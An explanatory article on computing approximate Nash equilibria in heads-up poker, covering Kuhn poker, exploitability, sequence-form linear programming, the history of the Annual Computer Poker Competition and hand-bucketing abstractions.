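# Computing approximate Nash equilibria in large zero-sum extensive-form games: the work driven by the computer poker competition

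## What does it mean to solve a poker game approximately?

In Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards and then bets over four rounds, called the preflop, flop, turn and river. The dealer turns up three public cards before the second round, one before the third and one before the last. A player can give up the hand by folding. If nobody folds, whoever makes the best five-card hand from their two private cards and the five public cards takes the pot. The heads-up form has two players, one of whom must put in a small blind at the start and the other a big blind of twice that size. In limit hold'em, the rules fix the size of each bet and allow at most four bets per round. In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet almost any amount, up to their whole stack.

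Heads-up poker is a zero-sum game because one player wins what the other loses. Mathematicians have known since von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 that each player in such a game has an optimal strategy. But Hold'em was far too large for the exact methods for computing one that were available when the Annual Computer Poker Competition began in 2006, so the groups that entered computed strategies close to optimal instead. "Close" has a precise meaning in this work, which requires a few definitions.

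### Poker with three cards

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), Kuhn reduced poker to a game small enough that he could find every optimal strategy by hand, and researchers still use it as a toy example. Two players each ante one unit and draw one card from a deck of three, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Player one either checks or bets one unit. After a bet, player two either folds and loses the ante, or calls, and then the higher card wins two units. After a check, player two can check or bet. If player two checks, the higher card wins one unit. If player two bets, player one must fold or call.

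The game can be written as a tree of moves that starts with the deal, a chance move with six equally likely outcomes. The betting can take five courses after each deal, so the tree has thirty leaves, each with a payoff. Game theorists call a game in this form an extensive-form game.

The tree alone does not show that each player's card is hidden from the other. When player one holds the 2, they cannot tell whether the opponent has the 1 or the 3. Those are two different nodes of the tree, but player one must act the same way at both. An information set is a set of nodes that the player to act cannot tell apart. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, six per player, with two nodes in each.

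A behavior strategy gives a probability for each action at each information set. With a mixed strategy, a player picks a complete plan at random before the deal and then follows it. If the game has perfect recall, meaning that players never forget their own past actions or anything they have seen, every strategy of one kind has an equivalent of the other kind (Schmid, 2013, *Game Theory and Poker*). Real poker has perfect recall, but some of the simplified versions that programs solve do not.

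In Kuhn's solution, player two always bets or calls with the 3, bluffs with the 1 one time in three after a check, and calls a bet with the 2 one time in three. Player one has a family of optimal strategies, one for each probability $\gamma$ of betting the 3 at the start. In each, player one bluffs with the 1 with probability $\gamma/3$, always checks the 2, and calls a bet with the 2 with probability $\gamma/3 + 1/3$. In the simplest strategy, where $\gamma = 0$, player one always checks, then responds to a bet by calling with the 3, folding the 1, and calling with the 2 a third of the time. One can then work out the result deal by deal.

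| Player one's card | Player two's card | After player one checks | Average payoff to player one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Player two checks and wins | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | Player two bets, player one folds | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | Player two bluffs a third of the time, player one calls a third of the bluffs | +2/3 |
| 2 | 3 | Player two bets, player one calls a third of the time | −4/3 |
| 3 | 1 | Player two bluffs a third of the time, player one calls | +4/3 |
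| 3 | 2 | Player two checks and loses | +1 |

The payoffs add up to −1/3 over the six deals, so player one loses an average of 1/18 per hand even with perfect play. Kuhn thought it plausible that this disadvantage comes from having to act first.

### Equilibrium, and the distance from it

Let $u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ be player one's expected payoff when the players use strategies $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. Player two's expected payoff is $-u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$. A best response to $\sigma_2$ is a strategy for player one that maximizes $u_1$ while $\sigma_2$ stays fixed. A strategy profile is a pair of strategies, one for each player, and it is a Nash equilibrium if each strategy is a best response to the other. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, uses an approximate version called an ε-equilibrium, which is a profile in which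 neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy.

The definition of equilibrium mentions only one particular opponent, the one in the profile, so it isn't obvious why an equilibrium strategy should be safe against everybody else. In a two-player zero-sum game it is, and the argument takes a few lines. Suppose $(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*)$ is an equilibrium that pays player one $v$. Player two is already playing a best response to $\sigma_1^*$, so no other strategy of player two can push player one's payoff below $v$:

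$$u_1(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2) \ge v \quad \text{for every } \sigma_2.$$

By the same reasoning with the players swapped, $u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2^*) \le v$ for every $\sigma_1$. Player one could announce $\sigma_1^*$ in advance and still expect at least $v$ against any opponent.

It also doesn't matter which equilibrium the strategy comes from. Suppose the first equilibrium pays player one $v$ and a second pays $w$. If player one uses a strategy from the first and player two uses one from the second, player one gets at least $v$ and at most $w$, so $v \le w$. Swapping the two equilibria gives $w \le v$. All equilibria therefore have the same payoff, the value of the game, which in Kuhn poker is −1/18 to player one. None of this holds with three players, where Schmid notes that players who each take their strategy from a different equilibrium may get arbitrarily high or low payoffs.

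Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of the guarantee. It is the amount beyond the game's value that a best response wins against the strategy, averaged over the two seats. For a profile $(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ that comes to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\max_{\sigma_1'} u_1(\sigma_1',\sigma_2) - \min_{\sigma_2'} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2')\right].$$

The value $v$ cancels because it enters once with each sign. Nobody knows the exact value of a game like hold'em beforehand, but we can still compute exploitability with two best-response calculations. In an ε-equilibrium the bracket is at most 2ε, so the exploitability is at most ε.

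Rock-paper-scissors provides a simple example. In *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Neller and Lanctot (2013) ask for the best response to an opponent who plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so it earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per round. Rock earns 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and scissors earns 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so paper is the best response. Because the game is symmetric with value zero, the exploitability of the 40/30/30 strategy is 0.1 per round. Exploitability describes the worst case and may be a poor guide to a given match. For example, an opponent who favors scissors would lose to this strategy.

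Suppose player one in Kuhn poker plays the $\gamma = 0$ strategy but never calls with the 2. Player two's best response is to bluff with the 1 every time. Player one's payoffs over the six possible deals are then −1, −1, −1, −1, +2 and +1, an average of −1/6, whereas perfect play would lose only 1/18. Never calling with the 2 therefore loses an extra 1/9 per hand in that seat. If the same player plays perfectly in the other seat, the exploitability is half of that, 1/18.

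An equilibrium strategy is not designed to win as much as possible from a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing each move with equal probability only breaks even on average against someone who always throws rock. In poker, however, some errors lose money against any sound opponent. A player who calls with the 1 when the opponent bets the 3 loses two units instead of one, and an equilibrium player wins the extra unit without trying to exploit the mistake.

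### Why working backward fails

The classic way to solve chess endgames or checkers positions is to work backward from the leaves of the game tree. One marks the final positions as won, lost or drawn, then gives each earlier position the value of its best move, up to the root. This works because the value of a position in these games depends only on what can still happen, not on how the players reached it.

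We can try the same thing at the bottom of the Kuhn poker tree, where player one holds the 2, has checked, and faces a bet. Folding loses 1. Calling wins 2 if player two holds the 1 and loses 2 if player two holds the 3. The better choice depends on how likely each card is, which depends on how often player two bluffs, a decision made higher up in the tree. If player two always bets the 3 and bluffs the 1 with probability $b$, the chance that the bet is a bluff is $b/(1+b)$, and the advantage of calling over folding is $(3b-1)/(1+b)$. So player one should call if $b > 1/3$ and fold if $b < 1/3$.

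Player two's decision likewise depends on player one's. If player one always checks, player two, holding the 1, should bluff if player one calls with the 2 less than a third of the time, and should not if player one calls more often. When player two bluffs with the 1 exactly one third of the time and player one calls with the 2 exactly one third of the time, both are indifferent and neither can gain by changing, so this is the equilibrium. A single pass through the tree from bottom to top could not find it, because solving each decision requires knowing the solution to the other.

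In 1995, Koller and Pfeffer explained the difficulty in terms of subtrees in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*. A program in the middle of a hand knows which information set it is in but not which node it is at, so it cannot simply cut out the tree below its current position. The opponent's information sets may also include nodes both inside and outside any piece it does cut out. Fixing one player's entire strategy removes the problem because every probability is then known. A program can therefore compute a best response, but not an equilibrium, in a single pass up the tree.

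### The sequence form and its linear program

The natural way to compute both players' strategies together is to treat all the probabilities as unknowns and optimize. The oldest method lists every deterministic plan for each player and puts the payoffs in a matrix called the normal form. In Kuhn poker, player one has 27 plans and player two has 64, which is manageable, but with $n$ cards the counts are $3^n$ and $4^n$. Leduc hold'em, a test game with six cards and two betting rounds, has only 288 information sets but more than $10^{86}$ deterministic strategies, according to *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017).

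Behavior strategies are compact, but they make the expected payoff contain products of a player's own variables. For example, the probability of reaching the leaf where player one checks and then calls depends on the probability of checking multiplied by the probability of calling, and both are unknowns. *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games* (Farina, 2023) lists the resulting lack of convexity as the drawback of behavior strategies and lists no drawback for the sequence form.

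The sequence form gets rid of the products by giving each one a name. A sequence is a list of one player's own moves on the way down the tree, ignoring chance and the opponent. For each card in Kuhn poker, player one has four: bet; check; check then call; check then fold. With the empty sequence that makes 13 for three cards, and player two has 13 as well. The variable attached to a sequence, its realization weight, is the product of the probabilities of the moves in it. For each of player one's cards the weights must satisfy

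$$x_{\text{bet}} + x_{\text{check}} = x_\varnothing = 1, \qquad x_{\text{check, call}} + x_{\text{check, fold}} = x_{\text{check}},$$

and no weight may be negative. Dividing $x_{\text{check, call}}$ by $x_{\text{check}}$ gives back the probability of calling. Perfect recall is what makes this bookkeeping possible, since it ensures that only one sequence of a player's own moves leads to each of that player's information sets.

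Now collect player one's weights in a vector $x$ and player two's in a vector $y$. The payoff matrix $A$ has a row for each of player one's sequences and a column for each of player two's. An entry adds up the payoffs at the leaves which that pair of sequences leads to, each multiplied by the probability of the chance moves on the way. Player one betting the 2 and player two folding the 1 to a bet, for instance, gives 1 × 1/6. Most pairs lead to no leaf at all: of the 169 entries for Kuhn poker only 30 are nonzero, one per leaf. The expected payoff to player one is

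$$x^\top A y,$$

which is linear in $x$ when $y$ stays fixed and linear in $y$ when $x$ does. Write the constraints as $Ex = e$ and $Fy = f$, with $x, y \ge 0$. Solving the game means finding

$$\max_x \min_y \; x^\top A y.$$

This is not yet a linear program, because a minimization sits inside the maximization. But for fixed $x$ the inner problem is an ordinary linear program in $y$, and by linear programming duality its minimum equals the maximum of $f^\top q$ subject to $F^\top q \le A^\top x$. The new vector $q$ has one entry for each of player two's constraints. Substituting the dual leaves two maximizations, which merge into one:

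$$\max_{x,\,q} \; f^\top q \quad \text{subject to} \quad F^\top q \le A^\top x, \quad Ex = e, \quad x \ge 0.$$

For Kuhn poker, this program has 20 variables. The optimal $x$ is an equilibrium strategy for player one, and the optimal objective is the value of the game, −1/18. A matching program gives player two's strategy. The answer is exact up to rounding error, and the size of the program grows only in proportion to the size of the game tree.

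Koller and Pfeffer built this method into Gala, a system that takes a description of a game's rules and returns optimal strategies. On versions of Kuhn poker with larger decks, solving the largest linear program took less than ten seconds. They expected to solve game trees with hundreds of thousands of nodes soon, but thought a complete solution of full-scale poker was unlikely. Bowling and colleagues report that in 2003 a group applied the method to simplified versions of limit hold'em and produced the first competitive poker program, and that in 2005 Gilpin and Sandholm solved Rhode Island hold'em, an invented game with 3.94 million information sets after they had removed its symmetries. Linear programming had reached about this point when the competition began. The obstacle was memory, which for efficient linear programming methods grows with the square of the number of information sets.

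### How large hold'em is

*Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) counts the competition's games exactly. The calculation for limit hold'em is short because the betting options in one round do not depend on the earlier rounds. On the river, a player can see 56,189,515,200 combinations of private and public cards, and 5,670 different betting sequences lead to a decision. Multiplying these gives about 3.19 × 10<sup>14</sup> information sets, nearly all of those in the game. Zinkevich and colleagues had given the same number of information sets but about 9.17 × 10<sup>17</sup> states, almost three times Johanson's count. The difference in states matters little because the memory a solver needs depends on the number of information sets.

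| Game | States | Information sets |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 24 | 12 |
| Limit hold'em | 3.16 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 3.19 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| No-limit, 2007–2008 (stacks of 500 big blinds) | 7.16 × 10<sup>75</sup> | 7.23 × 10<sup>72</sup> |
| No-limit, 2009 (stacks of 200 big blinds) | 1.38 × 10<sup>51</sup> | 1.39 × 10<sup>48</sup> |
| No-limit, from 2010 (stacks of 200 big blinds, smaller chips) | 6.31 × 10<sup>164</sup> | 6.38 × 10<sup>161</sup> |

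Merging hands that differ only in the names of the suits shrinks limit hold'em to 1.38 × 10<sup>13</sup> information sets without changing anything strategic. That is still 3.5 million times the size of Rhode Island hold'em. Just storing a finished strategy at one byte per action would take 33 terabytes.

Between 2009 and 2010, the no-limit game grew by more than 113 orders of magnitude because the big blind rose from 2 dollars to 100. Stacks stayed at 200 big blinds, and bets were still allowed in whole dollars. The game can hardly have become harder in the same proportion. As Johanson remarks, a player with a stack of 20,000 dollars gains little from treating a bet of 99 dollars differently from one of 101. Most of the states are therefore near-duplicates, but an exact method still has to handle every one of them, so an exact solution of no-limit hold'em was never a realistic prospect.

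Researchers measure how good an approximation is in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/g. Winning one big blind per hundred hands is 10 mbb/g. Zinkevich and colleagues used thousandths of a small bet, the bet size in the first two rounds of limit hold'em, but a small bet there equals the big blind, so the numbers are the same. Their benchmark is a player who folds every hand, losing the small blind (500 mbb/g) in one seat and the big blind (1,000 mbb/g) in the other, for an average of 750. A strategy with an exploitability above 750 mbb/g loses more in the worst case than folding every hand.

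Small differences in skill are hard to distinguish from luck. A player who is 10 mbb/g better than another needs over a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead. Bowling and colleagues used this to decide when an approximation is good enough to count as a solution. They consider an opponent who knows the perfect counter-strategy and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, which is about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand of limit hold'em has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the margin for 95% confidence in the lifetime average, 1.64 standard deviations, is $1.64 \times 5/\sqrt{61{,}000{,}000}$ big blinds, or roughly 1 mbb/g. If a strategy's exploitability is below that, even this opponent would have at least a one in twenty chance of finishing a lifetime of play behind, and Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially solved".

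## Why did a poker competition make this a research focus?

Before 2006, people who wrote poker programs had few good ways to find out whose was better. *Computer poker* (Rubin and Watson, 2011) describes the methods they used. Early programs played for imaginary money on an Internet Relay Chat server, where a steady profit in the upper tiers was a sign of strength. Others played against Sparbot, a University of Alberta program that came with the commercial product Poker Academy. The Annual Computer Poker Competition let researchers test their programs directly against each other's, over enough hands that luck did not decide most of the results.

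### The first tournament

The University of Alberta hosted the first competition in July 2006 at the conference of AAAI, an American society for artificial intelligence research. The game was heads-up limit hold'em. Littman and Zinkevich's *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* lists five teams. Alberta entered Hyperborean, Carnegie Mellon entered GS2, and Monash University in Australia entered Monash BPP. The other two teams were individuals, Teppo Salonen in California with BluffBot and Morten Lynge in Denmark with Teddy.

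Four programs played in each of two tournaments. In the bankroll tournament, each pair played 40,000 hands, and the program with the largest total winnings won. In the series tournament, each pair played 12,000 hands, and programs were ranked by how many opponents they beat. To reduce the effect of luck, the organizers had two programs play a thousand hands, cleared their memories, and then dealt the same cards again with the seats swapped, so that each program played both sides of every deal.

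Hyperborean won both tournaments. In the bankroll tournament it averaged 393 mbb/g, against 95 for BluffBot in second place. It beat BluffBot itself by only 51 mbb/g, with a standard deviation of 17, so most of its lead came from winning more than BluffBot did against the other two programs. One of these, Monash BPP, lost 723 mbb/g to Hyperborean, only slightly less than it would have lost by folding every hand. In the series tournament Hyperborean beat all three opponents, including GS2 by 184 mbb/g.

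The winning team, from the University of Alberta, had little time to prepare, so it entered older programs that it had tested thoroughly, according to its *Poker Chips versus Silicon Chips*. The programs were two versions of Sparbot, and Salonen had written BluffBot as his own version of the same program, according to another account from the university. All the top programs relied on game theory. GS2 needed about a minute to compute its strategies, so the organizers ran the series tournament at a slower pace, but Hyperborean still answered instantly. Michael Bowling, head of the Alberta group, expected the next year's programs to be much better at learning and adapting to each opponent.

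### More games, more entrants

The first competition seems to have been held in 2006, although Waugh and Bagnell (2014) date it to 2007 in *A Unified View of Large-scale Zero-sum Equilibrium Computation*. Littman and Zinkevich published their report in September 2006, and AAAI announced the 2007 event as the second. The competition became much larger in 2007, when it added no-limit hold'em and, according to AAAI's call for the 2008 event, received 43 programs from seven countries. The number of programs fell to 19 in 2008 and was 25 in 2009.

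The two tournaments of 2006 led to two standard ways of choosing a winner. Under the total-bankroll rule, the program that wins the most chips from the whole field comes first. Under the instant-runoff rule, the organizers remove the program with the worst average result, recompute the averages among those left, and repeat until one remains.

These rules can produce different winners. The *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008) gives full results for the 2008 no-limit event, in which Carnegie Mellon's Tartanian2-Beta had the highest average winnings of the four programs. But all of those winnings came from a weak entry by the University of Ballarat, and Tartanian2-Beta lost to both of the others. The runoff eliminated the Ballarat program first and then Tartanian2-Beta, which was last among the remaining three, and Hyperborean won the event by beating BluffBot. The bankroll rule favors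 a program that exploits weak opponents, whereas the runoff suits an equilibrium strategy, which on average cannot lose to anyone.

AAAI also added a multiplayer event in 2008, hoping for new techniques because the best methods for two players did not apply to more. It began with six players and changed to three in 2009. Gibson points out in *Meet Hyperborean, the Poker-Playing AI* (2012) that counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the iterative method behind many of the entries, is not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium with three players. Teams used it anyway, and the event mostly showed that this two-player method worked better in practice than anyone could prove. According to *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013), every winner of the three-player runoff from 2009 to 2012 played a strategy computed with CFR.

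Anyone could enter, and hobbyists did well throughout. In 2010, two individuals, Marv Andersen from Britain and David Lin from the United States, won the two heads-up limit divisions ahead of Alberta and the University of Auckland (University of Alberta, 2010). Entrants also ran the competition. Andrew Gilpin of Carnegie Mellon chaired it in 2008 while his team played, and Nolan Bard of Alberta did so in 2010.

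### How better algorithms turned into wins

Waugh and Bagnell credit the competition as the main reason computing equilibria in large games received so much attention. They explain that hold'em was too large for anyone to solve in full, so entrants solved an abstraction and used the resulting strategy to play the real game. An abstraction is a smaller game made by merging similar hands and leaving out bet sizes. Programs tended to be stronger when the abstraction resembled the real game more closely, so a team that could solve a larger abstraction had an advantage.

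The size of the abstraction a team could solve depended on its algorithm. The first entrants used standard linear programming software, whose memory use grows with the square of the game's size, so ten times the memory allows a game only about three times as large. With CFR, memory use grows in proportion to the game's size, so the same increase allows a game ten times as large. The excessive gap technique (EGT), a gradient method, also needed far less memory than linear programming. A better algorithm could therefore improve a team's results at the next competition without any new insight into poker.

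The backgrounds of the researchers behind the two methods support this account. Zinkevich, Johanson and Bowling, who introduced CFR, were all on Alberta's 2006 team. Gilpin, who led the work that applied EGT to these games, had written GS2 with Tuomas Sandholm. The first papers that Waugh and Bagnell cite on the two methods date from 2007 and 2008, just after the competition began. This timing fits their claim, though some of the work may have started before the competition.

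The 2012 limit event is a more direct test. IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament* reports that Eric Jackson, a hobbyist, won both divisions with his program Slumbot. Alberta and Jackson both used CFR, but Alberta had supercomputers and Jackson had only low-end machines with little memory. He stored the strategy on disk, which was slow, and the computation took four months. This let Slumbot use very little abstraction, so it could distinguish many hands that Alberta's Hyperborean treated as the same. Slumbot came closer to a true equilibrium than any other program, and Hyperborean finished a close second in the runoff.

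Equilibrium programs later dominated no-limit hold'em as well. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) finds that the top three programs of 2016 all solved an abstract game approximately and then used a translation rule to handle bets that the abstraction had left out. Carnegie Mellon's Baby Tartanian8 came first, beating Slumbot by only 12 mbb/g. The margins were so small that the organizers first announced the wrong order. Kevin Waugh, then the competition's chair, explained in *ACPC 2016* (2016) that the extra matches meant to separate the leaders had all used the same sequence of cards. New matches moved Baby Tartanian8 up from third place.

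A larger abstraction did not always win. Gibson notes that solving an abstract game does not guarantee how close the result is to equilibrium in the real game, although abstract games that distinguish more hands usually do better in practice. At a symposium held alongside the 2012 competition, Michael Johanson showed that the program closest to equilibrium had not always won the limit runoff in earlier years. Waugh and Bagnell's account still holds if larger abstractions only tended to do better, because a team deciding what to work on then had good reason to expect that a larger game would help.

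### What happened to the other approaches

Monash BPP used Bayesian reasoning, which means estimating the probabilities of hidden facts, such as the opponent's cards, and updating them as evidence comes in. In 2006 it beat only Teddy, though by a very large margin (1,168 mbb/g), and lost every match in the series tournament. Bayesian work continued, and AAAI's 2013 workshop, *Computer Poker and Imperfect Information*, included a paper on modeling a poker player with Bayesian networks and another on Slumbot's use of CFR.

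Case-based reasoning was more successful. The University of Auckland's program Sartre searched records of earlier competitions for situations like the current one and chose an action that had worked well there. According to the university's Game AI Group, Sartre finished sixth and seventh in the two limit divisions in 2009. In 2010 it came third in the limit bankroll event and second in the no-limit runoff. In 2011 it entered all six divisions, won the three-player bankroll event, and came second in four others. These were strong results for a program that did not solve a game, but many of the best players in its records were equilibrium programs, so part of its strength probably came from their calculations. In 2012 it did worse, losing 12 mbb/g in the three-player bankroll event while Hyperborean won 28.

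The competition itself created a problem for opponent modeling, the approach Bowling had expected to take over. For the 2012 limit bankroll event, Alberta built a program that kept a small collection of strategies and mixed them on each hand according to their expected winnings. It finished fourth, and Gibson reported afterwards that Alberta's ordinary equilibrium strategy would have done better in many of the matches. He suspected that too many opponents were themselves close to equilibrium, which left little to exploit. Exploiting weak programs still worked where there were enough of them. In the same year, Rod Byrnes's Little.Rock won the no-limit bankroll event by taking a lot of chips from the weaker entries.

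In *On the Construction, Maintenance and Analysis of Case-Based Strategies in Computer Poker*, Rubin (2013) counts equilibrium-finding algorithms among the successes of poker research and says alternatives that generalize from data had received less attention.

### Was it really the competition?

Interest in computer poker was growing anyway. Rubin and Watson describe a poker boom in the early 2000s, which they attribute to online play, televised games that showed the players' hidden cards, and an amateur's win at the 2003 World Series of Poker. They think academic interest rose similarly. For example, LIACC, an artificial intelligence laboratory in Portugal, began its poker research in 2008, and *Computer Poker Research at LIACC* (2013) links the timing to the game's popularity without crediting the competition. Sandholm gave a different reason in a 2007 press report that the Alberta group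 reproduced on its page for *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*. Sandholm said that chess no longer held much interest, while new algorithms for games like poker were improving quickly and had uses in negotiation and commerce.

Researchers had the idea of computing equilibria before the competition began, as Koller and Pfeffer's linear programs and Alberta's 2003 hold'em program show. Rubin and Watson credit both Alberta's research group and the competitions for the large number of poker programs that existed by 2011.

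Matches against professionals also brought poker research publicity. In 2007, Alberta's program Polaris played Phil Laak and Ali Eslami at limit hold'em, using duplicate deals. The humans finished 395 dollars ahead, but the University of Alberta found no statistically significant difference in skill over 3,990 duplicated hands. A year later, a new version beat a team of human players in Las Vegas (Harris 2008, *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch*). The matches' influence on research is hard to separate from the competition's, because the first match was held at the same AAAI conference as that year's tournament and the same Alberta group was behind both.

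Waugh was also not a neutral observer, having played on Alberta's 2008 team and later chaired the competition. "Mainly" is probably too strong as an account of why researchers took up poker at all, but it is more convincing as an account of why they spent so much effort on solving ever larger games. Alberta's research and the poker boom came first, but only the competition gave a dozen or more teams a yearly deadline, common rules and a ranking they could climb with a better solver. This judgment is based on timing and on what the entrants chose to do, and it can't be tested directly.

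### The end of the competition

The competition struggled for some years before it stopped. In 2015 the organizers replaced the regular event with one in three-player Kuhn poker, because AAAI had moved its conference forward by six months and entrants would not have had time to build new programs. In the call for participation for 2016, Waugh (2015) promised to run the limit hold'em events only if at least six teams were interested, because the steering committee felt that these events had "stagnated". The Alberta group had announced a near-exact solution of heads-up limit hold'em earlier in 2015, though Waugh did not give this as the reason.

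Money was also a problem. The 2017 event was due in January, but the no-limit results came out only in November. In Waugh (2017), *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*, the chair apologized for the delay and mentioned the work needed to stay within the budget. The program Intermission won under both ranking rules, but its lead in the bankroll ranking was significant with only about 65% confidence, and playing enough extra hands to settle it would have cost too much.

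Slumbot won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, in 2018, according to *OpenHoldem* (2020) and *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026). The organizers' messages don't confirm this, because the competition's online discussion group has no thread announcing results for 2018 or the end of the competition. The last results announcement there is for 2017, and the newest thread, from December 2018, is about a supposed bug in the hand records.

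Provost and colleagues, who work for a company with its own poker program, give two reasons for the closure. Programs had begun to beat the best humans at no-limit hold'em, and the competition's strict limits on computing power did not suit newer programs, which did much of their calculation during play. Waugh told entrants in 2015 that the competition's rented machines were considerably less powerful than many desktop computers, which fits the second reason. The budget trouble of 2017 may also have contributed. In 2021, Jackson opened Slumbot to other people's programs over the internet, so researchers could still test their work against the last champion.

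## How is a game too large to store made smaller?

Most entrants built an abstraction, solved it approximately, and then played hold'em by finding the matching situation in the abstraction at each decision and following the computed strategy there. Johanson (2016) calls this the Abstraction-Solving-Translation procedure.

### Models made by hand

In *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker* (2003), Billings, Burch and colleagues reduced limit hold'em from about 10<sup>18</sup> nodes to a handful of models with about 10<sup>7</sup> nodes each, choosing every simplification by hand. Lowering the cap on bets from four per round to three cuts the number of ways a betting round can end with both players still in the hand from nine to seven. This hardly changed the computed strategies, whereas a cap of two changed them radically. They also dropped whole rounds. One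 model stopped after the turn and paid each player their average share of the pot over the 44 possible river cards, and other models began at the flop.

Starting at the flop has the same problem as working backward, because the right way to play a flop depends on which hands the players would still hold at that point, and so on the preflop strategy. The program PsOpti1 treated all hands as equally likely. PsOpti2 first solved a preflop model, then used the solution to estimate each player's likely hands after each of seven preflop betting sequences. PsOpti2 lost to PsOpti1 by 90 mbb/g, although it should have been the better program. Billings and colleagues found programming errors in PsOpti2 and suspected that its preflop model grouped hands badly.

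The largest reduction came from grouping hands into buckets and making the strategy play every hand in a bucket the same way. Each player had only six or seven buckets per round. All but one grouped hands by their chance of winning. The last held weak hands that could become very strong, such as four cards of one suit, which need a fifth to make a flush. The computed strategy bluffed mostly with hands from this bucket. The small game replaces the cards with a pair of buckets, one for each player, and a table of probabilities for moving to another pair when the next card is dealt. Linear programming solved these small games in less than a day, using up to two gigabytes of memory.

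Billings and colleagues called the strategies "pseudo-optimal" because nothing guaranteed that they were accurate or even reasonable. The strategies still played respectably. Gautam Rao, one of the most successful online players of the time, beat PsOpti1 by 48 mbb/g over about 7,000 hands, too few to be conclusive. The team thought that an expert who understood the program's design could win 200 mbb/g or more. That estimate looks about right, since Zinkevich and colleagues later computed strategies that won 175 mbb/g against a program closely related to PsOpti1.

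### Merging hands without losing anything

Some hands can be merged without giving up optimal play. No suit in hold'em has an advantage, so before the flop the aces of spades and clubs are worth as much as the aces of diamonds and hearts. An optimal strategy stays optimal if its suits are renamed throughout. The four suits can be renamed in 24 ways, and a player who picks one of the resulting strategies at random before the deal keeps the full guarantee but treats both pairs of aces alike. So there is always an optimal strategy that doesn't depend on the names of the suits, and a solver can merge such hands from the start.

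Gilpin and Sandholm's algorithm GameShrink finds symmetries like this automatically. It works on a tree of the possible deals, which leaves out the betting and so is much smaller than the game tree. It merges two branches if their later cards can be matched up so that the payoffs are the same everywhere. An equilibrium of the smaller game then corresponds exactly to an equilibrium of the original, which is why this kind of abstraction is called lossless. But Kim and Sandholm (2026) point out in *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* that one has to know enough about the game to see that the betting can be left out. Without that knowledge, the algorithm must visit every leaf of the game tree.

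GameShrink made it possible to solve Rhode Island hold'em exactly. In that game, each player gets one private card and the dealer turns up two public cards one at a time. The full game tree has 3.1 billion nodes, but after the merging, the linear program was small enough for standard software to solve.

Lossless merging still leaves Texas hold'em far too large. In *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*, Fu, Yin and colleagues report how many hands remain. Before the flop, 1,326 holdings become 169. On the river, the 56 billion combinations of private and public cards become 2,428,287,420, a reduction by a factor of 23. To shrink the game further, a program has to merge hands that are different.

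### Ten buckets per round

Hand strength, the obvious measure for comparing hands, is the probability of winning given the cards the player can see, with a tie counting as half a win. It doesn't show how much that probability could change as more cards are dealt. For example, one hand may be certain to have a strength of 0.5 on the river, while another is equally likely to have a strength of 1 or 0. Both average 0.5, but the player with the second hand will know by the river whether to bet or give up.

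For this reason Zinkevich and colleagues used the average of the squared final strength, which is 0.25 for the first hand and 0.5 for the second. In general it equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so hands with uncertain futures get a bonus. Their 2007 abstraction for limit hold'em was then built in four steps:

1. Rank all two-card holdings by this measure and cut the ranking into ten buckets of equal size.
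2. Within each bucket, rank every combination of holding and flop, and again cut into ten.
3. Do the same on the turn within each of the resulting 100 buckets.
4. Do the same on the river within each of the resulting 1,000 buckets.

By the river, each hand has a label such as 7-3-9-2, meaning the seventh bucket before the flop, the third of that bucket's ten on the flop, and so on. There are 10,000 labels. The betting is the same as in the real game, with 5,670 sequences that lead to a river decision, so the river has 10,000 × 5,670 = 56.7 million information sets. The earlier rounds bring the total to 57.3 million, down from 3.19 × 10<sup>14</sup>. The number of states fell from 9.17 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 1.65 × 10<sup>12</sup>.

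They also solved versions with fewer buckets and played the strategies against each other in full hold'em.

| Buckets per round | States | Result against the ten-bucket strategy (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.45 × 10<sup>9</sup> | −20 |
| 6 | 2.77 × 10<sup>10</sup> | −14 |
| 8 | 2.76 × 10<sup>11</sup> | −6 |
| 10 | 1.65 × 10<sup>12</sup> | – |

Each strategy was within 3.4 mbb/g of equilibrium in its own small game, so the differences probably come mostly from the abstractions rather than from the solver's accuracy. This was good evidence that strategies computed in larger abstractions win more matches, at least among abstractions of the same design.

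### Hands with the same strength and different futures

Squared strength summarizes a hand's possible futures in one number, so hands with very different futures can get the same score. A hand certain to finish with a strength of 0.6 scores 0.36, and so does a hand that becomes unbeatable 36% of the time and is otherwise worthless, though any sensible player would treat the two differently.

Keeping the mean and the variance as separate numbers would help here, but Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen argue in *Potential-aware automated abstraction of sequential games* that this is not enough. Two hands can have the same mean and variance even if the next card resolves most of the uncertainty about one, while the other takes two more rounds. The first hand is better because the player pays less to find out how strong it is.

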